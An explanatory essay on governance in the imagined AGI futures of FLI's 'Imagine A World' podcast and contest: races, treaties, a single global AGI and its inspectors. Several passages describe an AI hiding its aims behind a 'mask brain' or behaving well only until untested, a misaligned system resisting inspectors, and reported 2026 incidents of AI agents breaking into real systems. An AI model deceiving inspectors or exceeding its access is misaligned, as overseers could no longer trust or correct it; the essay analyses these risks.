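# Governance and global coordination in the futures discussed on Guillaume Riesen's "Imagine A World"

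## What was "Imagine A World", and what did its contest ask of every imagined future?

The Future of Life Institute's *Imagine A World* (2023) is a podcast of eight interviews about invented futures. Each future is set in 2045, some years after people have built artificial general intelligence, and each has turned out reasonably well. The host, Guillaume Riesen, interviewed people who wrote these futures for a contest the institute held in 2022. Much of their discussion is about government, such as who controls the machines, how rival countries avoided fighting over them, and whether nation states still exist at the end.

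The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a non-profit that tries to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies. According to its notes to the first episode, it focuses mainly on artificial intelligence, nuclear weapons and biotechnology, and does policy advocacy, grantmaking and educational work.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system at least as capable as a person at nearly all intellectual tasks. The contest used much the same definition. In the Future of Life Institute's *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI's Worldbuilding Contest* (2022), an interview with two of the organisers, Yelizarova described AGI as AI "at least as good as a human in every task". Riesen uses a stricter definition in the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine* episode on the world "To Light", where AGI means a system "more capable than a human at all tasks". The difference matters for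 governance because governments would have much more room to act if AI matched people than if it outclassed them.

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what people want it to. Riesen divides the problem into making a system reliably pursue a given goal and choosing that goal. The first part is mostly engineering, but choosing the goal is closer to politics, because people want different things and somebody has to decide whose wishes count.

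An AI race is a competition between states or companies in which each cuts back on safety for fear that another will finish first. A developer that stops to run tests falls behind one that doesn't, so all of them may skip the tests even though each would prefer that everyone ran them.

### The contest and its ground rules

FLI opened the contest on 1 January 2022 and took entries until 15 April. It asked for worldbuilds, which are imagined worlds with working institutions and a history with dates, created for their own sake rather than as the backdrop to a novel or film. The institute thought popular media supplied plenty of dystopias but very few futures that anyone would want to live in.

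In the post that launched the contest, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) also hoped to meet collaborators outside its usual circle, get better at talking about risk, and pick up ideas for policy, which it said might come from the questions on arms races and the control of AGI. Aguirre recalled an earlier exercise, at an FLI meeting in 2019, in which some 40 or 50 people built worlds under similar rules. They came up with AI assistants that owe their user a fiduciary duty, the legal obligation of a doctor or lawyer to act in the client's interest. Two published papers followed.

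The contest offered up to $100,000 in prizes. There was one first prize of $20,000, two second prizes of $10,000 each, five third prizes of $2,000 each and ten fourth prizes of $1,000 each, and the judges could add a few more. Prizes increased with team size, so a team of five would share double the standard amount. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Worldbuilding competition*, 352 people in 144 teams from 44 countries took part, and 20 worldbuilds reached the final.

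An entry had four parts. One was a timeline from 2022 to 2045, with two events and one statistic for each year. Two short stories followed a day in somebody's life in 2045. A picture, film, piece of music or other non-text work brought the world to life, and a set of written answers explained how it functioned. All of it had to fit the same ground rules:

- The year is 2045.
- AGI has existed for at least five years.
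- Technology is advancing fast, and AI is changing one sector after another.
- The United States, the European Union and China keep a stable but uneasy balance of power.
- India, Africa and South America are quickly becoming major players.
- There have been difficulties, but no major war and no other global catastrophe.
- The world is not a dystopia, and its prospects are good.

Aguirre explained that the rule on the balance of power excluded both a single world government and a world splintered into a million small powers. He and his colleagues wanted AGI to be the one major change, with geopolitics otherwise much as it was in 2022.

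The entries deal with governance mostly in their written answers. The first question was, given that AGI had existed for years and humans were still alive, "how has your world ensured that AGI has remained safe and controlled". Another was "How has your world avoided major AI/AGI arms races and wars?" On the balance of power, teams had to explain "how and where is national decision-making power held" in China, the EU and the US, and how advanced AI had changed it. They also had to state whether one AI system was far more powerful than the rest, which new social institution had mattered, and which changes in how countries govern new technology had played a part. The blogger dw2 (2022), who entered the contest, answered all thirteen questions on the final list in *Timeline to 2045*.

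### What the rules did to the answers

These questions assumed that AGI stayed safe and that the great powers came to terms, and asked entrants to explain how. A team convinced that a race to AGI would probably end in disaster still had to submit a world that avoided it, and invent whatever treaties, agencies or voting systems that required. All eight worlds on the podcast coordinated well enough, but this is no evidence that the real world will, because the rules required it. FLI acknowledged that worldbuilding "is not prediction" and that entries had to be believable but did not have to describe the most probable future.

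Some guests also distinguished the world they had imagined from the future they expected. Michael Vassar, a former president of the Singularity Institute, said at the start of the Future of Life Institute episode on "Hall of Mirrors" that his best guess was that AGI would arrive much more slowly than in his story. Lara Mani, who studies the communication of catastrophic risk at Cambridge, discussed her team's world in the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine* episode on "Core Central". When Riesen asked how she felt about its vote on a single world government, she said it was a nice goal to aim for, given that the contest asked for hopeful futures, but she did not know how realistic it was.

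The rules also shaped the institutions that teams imagined. The US, the EU and China had to stay in balance, so no country could win the race and dictate terms to the others. Rivals had to agree, or something had to make their rivalry less dangerous. AGI had to exist by 2040, which left at most eighteen years after the contest to prepare for it. The rules also excluded major wars and catastrophes, so no team could use one to frighten governments into cooperating, as the Second World War helped to produce the United Nations. Teams that wanted a shock had to keep it small. In "Peace Through Prophecy" it is a brief clash that sinks a few ships, according to notes by BlueDot Impact, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety.

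*A year-by-year timeline to 2045* (dw2, 2022) repeatedly relies on small shocks. A cyber war between Iran and Israel in 2024 contributes to new international commitments. The two Koreas exchange missiles in 2027, the regime in the North changes, and the two countries make peace. A cyber battle over Taiwan in 2028 leaves governments more determined to avoid another. Meanwhile, a group of sixteen democracies grows to ninety and, from 2034, enforces rules against the accidental creation of dangerous AGI. By 2041, everyone on earth lives in a full democracy, compared with 6.4% of people in 2023.

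In this history, people learn the right lesson from every crisis, as they more or less must for the story to reach its ending. The written answers credit a new generation of leaders with a "never again" resolve, but why these leaders would respond with restraint still needs explaining, since frightened governments so often arm themselves. The entry is more definite about verification, where it describes a mechanism that readers could examine and dispute. Narrow AI systems (built for one kind of task) watch for weapons of mass destruction under an agreement that borrows from the inspection of chemical and biological weapons.

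Several readers of the launch post doubted that the contest's rules were compatible with each other. One expected superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, within a couple of years of AGI, and complete upheaval once it arrived. This reader therefore thought no plausible story could include both five years of AGI and a recognisable balance of power. An organiser replied that the aim was a scenario "interesting (AGI) but not too interesting". Forecasters on the website Metaculus at the time gave about a 20% chance to a takeoff of more than 60 months, and the contest was varying one thing at a time, not claiming that the result was the most likely future.

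Another commenter defended the dates with a calculation. The commenter assumed that the world economy doubles over eight years, growing about 9% a year, before it ever doubles in two. "AGI" here means the technology in use when growth reaches 9%, which the commenter placed halfway through the eight-year doubling. The remaining four years and the two-year doubling that follows put at least six years between AGI and the real upheaval, so a story set five years after AGI falls before it. The critic replied that even such a gradual change would disrupt geopolitics at least moderately. That objection had merit, because the calculation supports the dates but doesn't explain how the balance between the US, the EU and China could stay steady, which is the harder rule to satisfy.

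Aguirre acknowledged the tension between such a powerful technology and such a familiar world, and left the entrants to resolve it. This difficulty was what attracted Mako Yass, who won first prize. He told Riesen that he had seen people call the specification impossible, that they had a really good point, and that he could see holes in it.

### The podcast and its host

FLI released the first two episodes on 5 September 2023 and then one a week until 17 October. Most run about an hour. Recorded announcements at the start and end warn listeners that the ideas are "not to be taken as FLI endorsed positions".

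In the "Core Central" and "To Light" episodes, Riesen also narrates short links between interview segments, which sum up the world so far and introduce the next topic. These links can simplify the worlds they describe. He introduces "Core Central" as a world where humanity is unified under a single government, but one of his guests explains that the timeline stops just before countries vote on whether to form one.

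He mentions in the same conversation that his background is in neuroscience and cognitive science. He draws on it when the guests compare their AGI to an octopus with partly independent arms, bringing up alien hand syndrome, a condition in which part of a person's body seems to act against their will. He also repeatedly asks who would gain and who would lose. He asks the "Core Central" guests who would "most benefit from or be threatened by" centralisation, and how it would feel to watch one's own country disappear into something larger. He asks Yass whose morality would be used to judge a machine's thought sinister, and what should happen to people who refuse the new technologies.

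The eight worlds differ widely in who is in charge. The description of "Peace Through Prophecy" below follows the account by Wagner, one of its creators, in *Here are the finalists from FLI's $100K Worldbuilding Contest*.

| Date (2023) | World | Guests | Prize | Who holds power in 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 September | "Peace Through Prophecy" | Jackson Wagner, Holly Oatley | Second | Governments that use prediction markets and new forms of voting |
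| 5 September | "Crossing Points" | Elaine Czech, Vanessa Hanschke | Second | Countries, with AGI under heavy regulation |
| 12 September | "Core Central" | John Burden, Henry Shevlin, Lara Mani | Second | Governments that share one worldwide AGI |
| 19 September | "Digital Nations" | Conrad Whitaker, Tracey Kamande | Unclear | Nations without territory, some with AI founders |
| 26 September | "To Light" | Mako Yass | First | Humanity and an aligned AGI, no longer separate |
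| 3 October | "AI for the People" | Chi Rainer Bornfree | Third | Citizens who make law on randomly selected committees |
| 10 October | "Hall of Mirrors" | Michael Vassar | Third | Nobody clearly; the old institutions are shells |
| 17 October | "Computing Counsel" | Mark L | Third | Rival companies, and individuals with AI advisers |

FLI announced two second prizes, but its show notes list three second-place winners and give no place for "Digital Nations". The Cambridge team originally entered "Core Central" as "Meraki", the title used in *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022), a notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

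Quotations from the interviews need care because software produced the transcripts. Riesen appears as "P. Elm Reason" in one and "Piaum Reason" in another, and a mention of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it, becomes "a good high school". The transcripts also don't label speakers. Context usually distinguishes the host from his guests, but often not Burden from Shevlin, so some of their remarks can be attributed only to the pair. The show notes are a better guide to names, but they are inconsistent too. Hanschke appears as "Hampshire" on the Future of Life Institute's (2023) page for her own episode.

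## How did the imagined worlds avoid an AI race?

In "To Light", Mako Yass's contest-winning world, a laboratory test ends the race. Researchers learn to read what an AI system predicts, and they find one that predicts humanity will die out after its release. Frightened governments form an alliance that takes charge of the most advanced AI research, which gives researchers time to build a safe AGI.

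Yass started from an idea that he called "the naturalness of agency" in his interview with the Future of Life Institute. He believes researchers who keep training more powerful systems will one day suddenly get one that makes its own plans and acts on them. People tend to get things wrong the first time, and he thinks they would have no second try because the system would be stronger than they are. Riesen doubted that intelligence, independence and power had to arrive together. Yass said it would be good news if they didn't, since people could use an intelligent system with no goals of its own to work out how to build a safe one. He also expects the change to come fast, perhaps four years after self-driving cars, which would leave governments little time to negotiate once the danger was obvious.

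### A forecast of extinction

The test is a catastrophe demonstration, which shows that an AI system itself predicts its release would end in disaster. Yass calls it a "Demonstration of Cataclysmic Trajectory" (plural "DemonCatTs") and the activity "demoncatting", which the transcript spells "demancatting" and "democating". Riesen expands the name with "catastrophic", a word Yass had deliberately avoided. Yass thought some enormous changes would be very good, and he couldn't think of a question for the AI that would distinguish them from the bad ones. He feared that if leaders learned to forbid every great upheaval, they would freeze the world as it was.

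To run the test, researchers look inside the system for facts that any competent mind would hold, and recognise them by how they connect. For example, they might find two symbols that share a property, with the first above the second. Those relations alone could mean almost anything, but with enough of them only one reading fits, such as that the sky and the ocean are both blue and the sky is on top. The researchers use these facts to work out the rest of the system's internal language. Then they find the process by which the system asks itself questions, and insert their own. If this works, the system answers as truthfully as it would answer itself, because it doesn't recognise that the questions come from someone else.

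One of Yass's sample questions is whether anything like a human would still be walking around an Earth-like place a century after the system got unrestricted, unmonitored access to the internet. The researchers might be able to read only simple physical concepts, so he also drafted a cruder question about how many human-shaped skeletons the system expects to find in the solar system.

They take an alarming answer to world leaders. Yass expects evidence about an existing machine to persuade people more than arguments about hypothetical ones. In his story, AI companies first coordinate through a Human Alignment Taskforce. Governments then form the Allied World for Strong Artificial Intelligence (AWSAI). All the major powers take part, and every advanced AI research institution has to join, including those that could build AGI but say they are building something less capable.

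The shock could stop a race by convincing both rivals that whoever builds AGI first will die along with everyone else, which would leave them nothing to race for. But the test examines only one system, and the rivals need to believe this about AGI in general. A company might decide that its competitor's design was dangerous but its own was safe. A government might suspect that a rival had published a frightening result to slow it down.

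Yass's remedy for suspicion is openness, much of which comes from virtual reality. In his timeline, the average user spends almost 90% of their waking hours in it by 2037, wearing what look like ordinary glasses. Meeting someone from another organisation is then as easy as meeting a colleague, and Yass wonders whether organisations could stay separate. He told Riesen he didn't know how an arms race could happen in that situation, and that it might be impossible.

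The explanation is weakest on secret laboratories, which use guards, contracts and security clearances to keep their staff away from outsiders. A government that wanted a lead could ban the glasses at work. Yass has also acknowledged that AWSAI would expose more than he first intended. Inspections thorough enough to find hidden AI projects would also find other secret programmes, so members would have to disclose all their advanced technology research. A great power might accept inspections of its AI laboratories but not of its weapons.

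Riesen pressed Yass on why developers would go looking for bad news about their own systems, when the search is hard work. Yass said they already have a strong reason, since none of them wants a misaligned AI to destroy the habitat they live in. He conceded that an organisation's decisions don't always reflect what the individuals in it want, and he wasn't sure what would fix this. He said vast public funding for an alignment programme inside every AI research organisation "would be nice".

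Riesen also thought that cooperation on this scale would be very hard today, even if motivated by fear. Yass agreed that the world probably couldn't build this alliance yet, and said most of his story deals with that problem and what would have to happen first. Before the contest, he had seen no solution to the geopolitical problem and had hoped instead that companies would do the right thing. While writing the entry, he found one possible solution, with "no guarantee" that it would work.

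He expects surveillance to spread in any case. He thinks some countries will end up either as police states or with what he calls true transparency, an idea he credits to David Brin's book *The Transparent Society*. People are watched in both, but under true transparency they can also watch the authorities and hold them to account. AWSAI needs true transparency because governments control military research, and nobody could trust an agreement that exempted governments.

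Yass has raised further doubts in writing. A system that expected an inspection could build a "mask brain", a large, easily read set of harmless beliefs for the inspectors to find. It would hide its real aims in a "shadow brain", which might be small and encrypted, until nobody was checking any more. Yass says he doesn't know how to prevent this. The test can also raise a false alarm if the number of human skeletons falls because people have chosen to live in some other form, which his story treats as a happy ending.

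He defends the test on the grounds that it only has to produce a clear and frightening result some of the time, which is reasonable for an alarm. But a company under pressure to release its product would be tempted to publish a reassuring result as proof of safety. Yass wants much better questions answered before anyone releases an AGI, but it is unclear who would make a company do that before AWSAI existed.

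In Yass's timeline, AWSAI's convention needs only a week of relaxed discussion to decide how to combine the wishes of everyone on earth. Yass admits that this is a joke and that he doesn't expect it, but he didn't want to forecast endless quarrelling in case the forecast helped to bring it about.

### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

"Peace Through Prophecy" also has an alarm, in this case a war that almost happens. The Future of Life Institute introduces the episode by asking whether governments will take new technologies seriously without "a dramatic event, such as an AI-driven war". Wagner (2022), in *[Fiction] Improved Governance on the Critical Path to AI Alignment by 2045*, sets the near-war in 2038, when military AI systems on both sides of the South China Sea respond to ambiguous manoeuvres by recommending a more aggressive posture. Each side's move sets off the other's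 system, and for about a day the United States and China each believe that the other is invading. High-level talks end the crisis.

Wagner compares this "Flash Crash War" to the financial crash of 2010, when automated trading systems reacted to one another faster than people could follow. No machine in the war pursues a goal of its own. He calls the war a fire alarm, and it works as one in his story because governments have spent the previous decade improving how they make decisions, so they draw the right conclusion from it. State control alone hadn't made anyone safer, because governments had rushed to nationalise their AI laboratories earlier in the 2030s while paying too little attention to alignment.

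The superpowers adopt the Delhi Accords in 2040. They merge their leading laboratories into a single Alignment Project and take chip factories and supercomputers into public ownership so that nobody can build powerful AI elsewhere. These controls are based partly on those for uranium and long-range missiles. Companies and individuals can still use weaker AI through a supervised connection. The accords also cap inequality and the pace of economic growth, partly to keep countries from competing.

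Wagner draws on the philosopher John Rawls to explain why rivals would sign this agreement. Rawls imagined people choosing the rules of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing whether they would be rich or poor. They would choose fair rules, since any of them might end up at the bottom. Wagner thinks AI could put states in a similar position, because capabilities would be changing too quickly for any government to tell who would come out ahead. He adds that the far future may be too strange for winning and losing to mean much.

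A calculation that is not from Wagner or the podcast shows how far the argument applies. Two states compete for a prize of size 100. Each values a share of it at the square root of the share's size, so the first half is worth more to a state than the second. An even split is worth √50, or about 7.07, to each state. In a race, the winner takes the whole prize, which it values at √100, or 10, and the loser gets nothing. A state with probability *p* of winning therefore values the race at 10*p*. An added 20% risk that the race ruins everyone lowers this value to 0.8 × 10*p*, or 8*p*.

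| Own chance of winning | Value of racing | Value of racing with a 20% risk of ruin | Value of an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.00 | 4.00 | 7.07 |
| 75% | 7.50 | 6.00 | 7.07 |
| 90% | 9.00 | 7.20 | 7.07 |

A state will prefer racing to sharing only if it thinks its chance of winning is above about 71%, or above 88% with the risk of ruin. Two states that each put their chance at 50% will both want to share, as Wagner's argument predicts. But a state that is sure of its lead has no reason to accept an even split, even if it is mistaken. Without the risk of ruin, two states that each put their own chance at 75% will both race, although they can't both be right.

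They could still strike an uneven bargain. Without the risk of ruin, a state with a 90% chance would accept any share above 81, and a rival with a 10% chance would accept any share above 1. Both would gain from a 90 to 10 split, but this is very different from the fair rules Rawls had in mind. It also rewards whoever was ahead when the talks began, which gives everyone a reason to race beforehand.

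Fear of disaster, unlike uncertainty about who would win, can give even a state that is certain to win a reason not to race. If the risk of ruin is above 29%, an even split is better for that state than racing. A catastrophe demonstration like Yass's would work by convincing leaders that the risk was far higher than they had thought. Wagner's near-war is less direct evidence, because it shows that automated armies are dangerous but not whether AGI is.

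An agreement signed before anyone knows who is ahead also has to last once they find out. A state that signed thinking its chances were even will be tempted to leave if it later finds itself well ahead. The Delhi Accords deal with this by merging the laboratories, so that no country has a separate lead to discover. This strong remedy requires governments to hand over their best technology when they trust each other least. Wagner doesn't expect as much luck in the real world as in his story. He thinks better government might help a great deal by 2070 but not by 2030.

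### Quarantine, scarcity and mock wars

In "Hall of Mirrors" there is no race because almost nobody tries to build AGI. The only AGI is Siren, which DeepMind keeps under strict quarantine. Its keepers screen anyone who comes near it and continue to monitor even people who have only heard its music. Other AI systems are good enough at everyday work that most people can't tell them from AGI, so there is little demand for AGI itself. High computing costs, scarce expertise and political quarrels over funding hold back everyone else.

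Michael Vassar doesn't offer this as a policy. He told the Future of Life Institute that letting Siren have more than the tiniest effect on the world would end the world almost at once, and that people would eventually need a more permanent solution than confining Siren. He thought such a world had a more than 70%, perhaps more than 80%, chance of falling apart well before reaching the state he describes. He also found it "extremely contrived" that AGI could arrive even as fast as it does in his story and be met with enough caution to give people more than a fraction of a percent chance of survival. The restraint in his story comes mostly from neglect, and it would last only until some government or investor noticed what Siren could do.

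"Crossing Points" also relies on the cost of running AGIs, but adds a regulator. AGIs need so much computing power that few exist, and a United Nations consortium supervises them closely. Governments and industry use them for particular jobs, such as predicting the effects of a policy. Vanessa Hanschke, one of the creators, told the Future of Life Institute that people too often picture AI as magic in a cloud, when it runs in data centres that use a great deal of energy. Large data centres are hard to hide, which makes regulation easier. If AGIs became cheaper to run, though, the consortium would have many more machines to find.

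One of these AGIs decides where to put stockpiles and trade routes to reduce tension between countries. Countries then start to fight over who controls it. The AGI has foreseen this and sets up a virtual war in which they compete for shares that give them a say in how it is updated. Nicol Ogston, a British civil servant on the team, came up with the idea. His teammate Elaine Czech was a little unsure of the details, but said it sounded like betting on sports, in that people put their shares behind, say, Russia or China, and the side they back gets virtual assets to fight with. She compared it to what the Olympics were supposed to do.

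The team assumes that people are aggressive and will stay that way, so a contest with real stakes might give that aggression an outlet. But the stakes would also give a losing country strong reason to reject the result. Unlike a losing Olympic team, it would lose influence over a machine that decides where its supplies go. Neither guest explained what would stop it from turning to ordinary force.

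### The alarms of 2026

Three years after the podcast, AI companies began to publish evidence that looks a little like Yass's alarm. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, from September 2026, Anthropic examined four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt to conceal the behaviour. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its own agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* An OpenAI agent also breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June. The government heard about it only in September, according to Information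 Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

The Australian prime minister called the breach "completely unacceptable", though he thought its direct effects were minor. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September to outlaw superintelligent AI, which has not become law. Reason covered it in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* The administration had acted before most of the disclosures. A June order called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for a few weeks. Lawfare described both measures in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*,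 but neither they nor the bill commit a rival country to anything.

The real incidents led to nothing like AWSAI, but they only partly test Yass's idea. He imagined a machine that itself forecast human extinction. The real incidents did limited damage, and people could reasonably read them as recklessness, poor test design or an early warning of something worse. They may have raised leaders' estimates of the risk without raising them nearly enough that a country that expects to win would rather share.

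Some people have proposed slowing down without waiting for a clearer warning. *AI 2040: Plan A*, by Daniel Kokotajlo's team at the AI Futures Project, would replace the race with about a decade of slower and more transparent development, partly to gain time to solve alignment (interview in Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). Like Yass, Kokotajlo relies on rivals being able to see what the others are doing.

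On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. The Next Web reported the plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, to set the limits. Four days later Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* he also argued that perplexity misses much of a model's capability, is easy to game, and would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success. If he is right, a company could stay under the agreed limit and still race to make its models more capable.

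## Could one AI system serve every government?

In "Core Central", the world's governments stop competing over AGI because they all use the same one. It helps them run hospitals, schools and economies, and by 2045 their countries are about to vote on becoming a single state. Jackson Wagner, who wrote a rival entry, thought "Core Central" read like a United Nations report and felt like a "consensus optimistic baseline scenario".

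Seven researchers at two Cambridge centres wrote it. Riesen put most of his questions to John Burden, who studies AI risk, and Henry Shevlin, a philosopher who works on consciousness in AI. He interviewed Lara Mani separately.

### How the system fits together

The team calls its AGI the core system. Its coordinating part, Core Central, runs on a supercomputer under Marie Byrd Land, a region of Antarctica that no country claims. According to a summary of the world published by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), Core Central directs other cores for continents, regions, and fields such as health and education.

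Burden told CSER that regional cores gather information and hand tasks to specialised cores, which carry them out or delegate parts of them. If a region's hospitals ran short of beds, for example, its core would collect the figures and pass the problem to a health core. The cores also negotiate directly with each other over what each needs from the rest.

They need this independence because signals take time to cross the planet. The guests in the Future of Life Institute interview said the wait would be "almost agonizingly slow" for a mind that fast. Burden's main inspiration was the octopus, whose arms contain much of its nervous system and can act partly on their own. In the core system, even the arms are more intelligent than people. Shevlin compared the system to global workspace theory, which describes consciousness as a kind of central clearing house that settles differences between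 parts of the brain and sets one policy for all of them.

Most people rarely notice the cores, which are too alien to talk to. They deal instead with Avatars, cheerful and often embodied characters who work as teachers, doctors, therapists and diplomats. The Avatars exchange information with the cores almost constantly.

### From trading blocs to a vote

Some of the groundwork comes before AGI. After a few frightening incidents with runaway AI, governments spend much more on alignment research and require AI systems to be aligned and explainable. According to notes by BlueDot Impact, they impose sanctions on countries that won't agree. Meanwhile, the European Union becomes more of a federation, and South America and Africa form similar unions that begin as trading blocs.

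Governments then bring the core system into their administrations because it raises living standards. Since it also advises their neighbours, it looks for decisions that suit several countries at once, which the guests described as a sort of "unintentional cooperation". Countries that stayed out see how well the others are doing and join. By 2043, about three years after the first AGI, every government has joined.

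Riesen asked what the vote on a world government would change if the system was already involved in every country's affairs. The answer was that it would not change much, just as the EU could federalise now after its members had already done much of the work by joining their economies and building a common culture. But Europeans have spent some seventy years doing this, and in "Core Central" most of the world would have had far less time to find out whether it liked being governed this way.

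The guests expected smaller nations to gain, because the system would represent their wishes, and historically powerful nations to lose some standing. Dictators would lose unchecked power, though their people would probably benefit. This is a fair account of who wins, but it makes universal adoption harder to believe. A dictator can often keep a useful system out of the country, and has good reason to if it threatens his rule. The guests said leaders would find it hard to refuse higher living standards, but this applies most to leaders who have to win elections.

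### Who checks the system?

The core system grew out of research on brain simulation. Its designers copied the general pattern of connections in the human mind, without uploading any particular person, and trained an AI on that base. In the story, this allows people to find out what the system is trying to do, a process called intent analysis. The guests took the idea from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who defines an aligned AI as one that tries to do what people want, even if it sometimes fails.

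Riesen objected that an intention can be a story an agent tells about itself, and that the story may be wrong. The answer was that inspectors would look at the system's plans as well as its goals. One guest had retold a tale by the video-maker Tom Scott about a copyright AI that notices unlicensed music in people's memories and deletes it. The AI's goal of protecting musicians sounds harmless, but inspectors who could read its plan to go into everybody's brain and destroy the relevant neurons would stop it.

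The guests acknowledged that nobody yet knows how to build such a tool. An AI might deceive itself about its intentions, or behave well only until it was sure that nobody was testing it. To keep it unsure, testers would have to fool a system that may be smarter than they are.

Once the system is running, it is monitored by the Preservation and Alignment Organization (PAO), a United Nations agency where about 10,000 people work alongside parts of the AI. Its officers, some human and some Avatars, check that Core Central takes account of values from many cultures. Burden stressed that the PAO can keep a system aligned but can't align it in the first place. A system with any goal has a reason to protect that goal, because it will achieve less of it if somebody gives the system a different one. The system would therefore help its inspectors if it were already well aligned and resist them if it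 weren't, so the PAO is useful only if earlier researchers succeeded in aligning it.

It also isn't independent. An AI system founded the PAO, the first social institution any AI created, and the system under inspection supplies some of the inspectors. This might work well enough when a single core goes wrong, because Core Central would treat that core like a cancer and remove it. Neither guest explained who would remove Core Central if it went wrong.

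Riesen worried about what else this immune system would destroy. A core might develop a harmless wish to write the most beautiful music, and the system might remove it for no longer being aligned. The guests accepted that large, almost monolithic systems can become static. They had built the system to keep humans alive and had given it no reason to value the AI itself, so Core Central might be willing to destroy part of itself. Perhaps it could give the core a new job instead, but one guest asked what guarantees that a core that can drift from education to gardening won't drift "from gardening to murder".

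That is a good reason to investigate every change of purpose, but not to delete every core that changes. Deleting them also keeps the system's original values in place permanently, including any mistakes in them.

### One AGI or several?

In "Core Central", only AGI is centralised, and many suppliers still offer ordinary AI such as chatbots and image recognition. Riesen asked whether a good outcome required centralising AGI, and the guests said it depended on the kind of system. They had imagined an AGI that acts in the world and pursues its own goals. Two such AGIs might both aim to help humanity but differ slightly about how, and that difference could become a serious conflict once each acted on its own view with superhuman ability. Countries go to war over differences in values, and people could be caught between AGIs fighting over which can help them best.

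The argument against having two AGIs is weaker if they can bargain with each other. Cores with different jobs already negotiate within the core system, and separate AGIs might do the same. But they would have no Core Central to overrule them, so the case for one system depends on how far people can trust Core Central.

A rough calculation, which is not the guests', shows why people might reasonably disagree. Suppose each AGI has a 10% chance of turning out badly aligned, independently of the others. With five AGIs, the chance that at least one is bad is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, but the chance that all five are bad is one in 100,000. One system is therefore much safer if a single bad AGI could ruin everything, while five are safer if good AGIs could contain a bad one. The case for five would be weaker if developers copied each other's methods, because they would also share each other's mistakes.

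Later work on AI scenarios leaves the choice open. *The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, builds five scenarios by varying how fast AI improves and whether one dominant actor or several competitors develop it. It also warns that AI could concentrate power in the hands of whoever controls the models, chips and data centres.

The guests were just as divided about a single world government. It could help with climate change and nuclear weapons, where each country gains by leaving the sacrifices to others, but all of them suffer when every country does this. It could also become totalitarian. The guests hoped that AI would restrain the worst in people while people restrained the AI. This requires each side to be able to stop the other, and people would find it difficult to stop a system they relied on to run their hospitals. Mani didn't know how realistic unification was.

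### Values, measurements and data

Riesen asked whether any core would take its own country's side if every core is part of one system. The guest who answered wasn't sure, but he thought the core system would keep looking ahead and "nudge" the world towards unity by reducing inequality and breaking down arbitrary barriers, sometimes through measures that were unpopular at first.

This admission makes the cooperation look less accidental. Governments think they are adopting a better adviser, but the adviser is working towards a world with fewer separate governments. Somebody also has to decide which barriers are arbitrary. A border or a language law may seem pointless to an administrator but matter a great deal to the people it protects.

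Mani said the team had worried about treating everyone alike, since one region's needs may be vastly different from another's, and that the smaller cores were meant to serve communities more closely. This design helps with local needs but doesn't settle what happens when two communities want incompatible things. Riesen pointed out that a system built to preserve humans might also neglect animals and AIs. The guests agreed that choosing whose interests to include would be very tricky in the real world too.

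Even with agreed values, a government needs a way to tell whether it is serving them. The core system analyses proposed laws, and Riesen wondered whether it would favour easily measured things, such as national income, over things like fulfilment. The guests recognised this danger as Goodhart's law. If a ministry judges hospitals by the length of their waiting lists, for example, some hospitals will shorten them by refusing to add patients.

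The guests hoped to escape the trap by taking many things into account. A hospital that cheated on waiting lists would then probably look worse on survival or patient reports, which should expose crude cheating. But somebody must still decide how to weigh one good against another, and anything without a measure is left out. An AGI would also be much better than a hospital manager at finding policies that improve every figure while leaving people worse off.

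Measuring more things requires collecting more data. Riesen called the world a "mostly positive surveillance state", and its history includes leaks of personal information. The guests found data collection easier to accept when the data went to alien cores that wouldn't judge people or try to sell them things. They also assumed that people could opt out. Shevlin, who had been teaching a course on privacy, said some of his students taught in high schools and found it very hard to make teenagers care about privacy.

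They suggested differential privacy as one protection. It adds random noise to statistics so that nobody can learn much about any one person from them. Formally, if two databases differ only in one person's record, the probability of any given set of results may differ between them by a factor of at most *e*^ε, where a smaller ε gives more privacy. With ε at 0.1, the factor is about 1.11. This suits a system that needs the number of people in a city who have diabetes. It offers little protection to a patient whose doctor is an Avatar, because the Avatar is part of the core system and needs to identify who has diabetes.

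### Joining freely, and leaving

The guests treated adoption of the core system as voluntary. One of them was uneasy that a country using it would benefit massively while its neighbours did not, and said he was "still not sure how I feel about this part".

He was right to hesitate. Imagine a country that rates its situation at 10 if nobody uses the system. Joining would add 2 for wealth and subtract 3 for lost independence, leaving it at 9, so it stays out. Then neighbours who care less about independence join, investment and skilled workers follow them, and the country's rating falls to 7. Now it joins, because 9 is better than 7. Nobody forced it to join, but by its own rating it is worse off than when it began. Countries have adopted railways and computers under similar pressure, and few people call that coercion. But a country could buy railways from several suppliers, whereas here there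 would be only one system, and it would also advise the country's parliament.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a general version of this argument. It argues that states and economies have served people reasonably well because they needed people to work and take part. When AI can do more of this, competition pushes decision-makers to reduce human involvement, and those who resist lose their place to those who don't. People could lose their influence irreversibly even if no AI ever plans to seize power.

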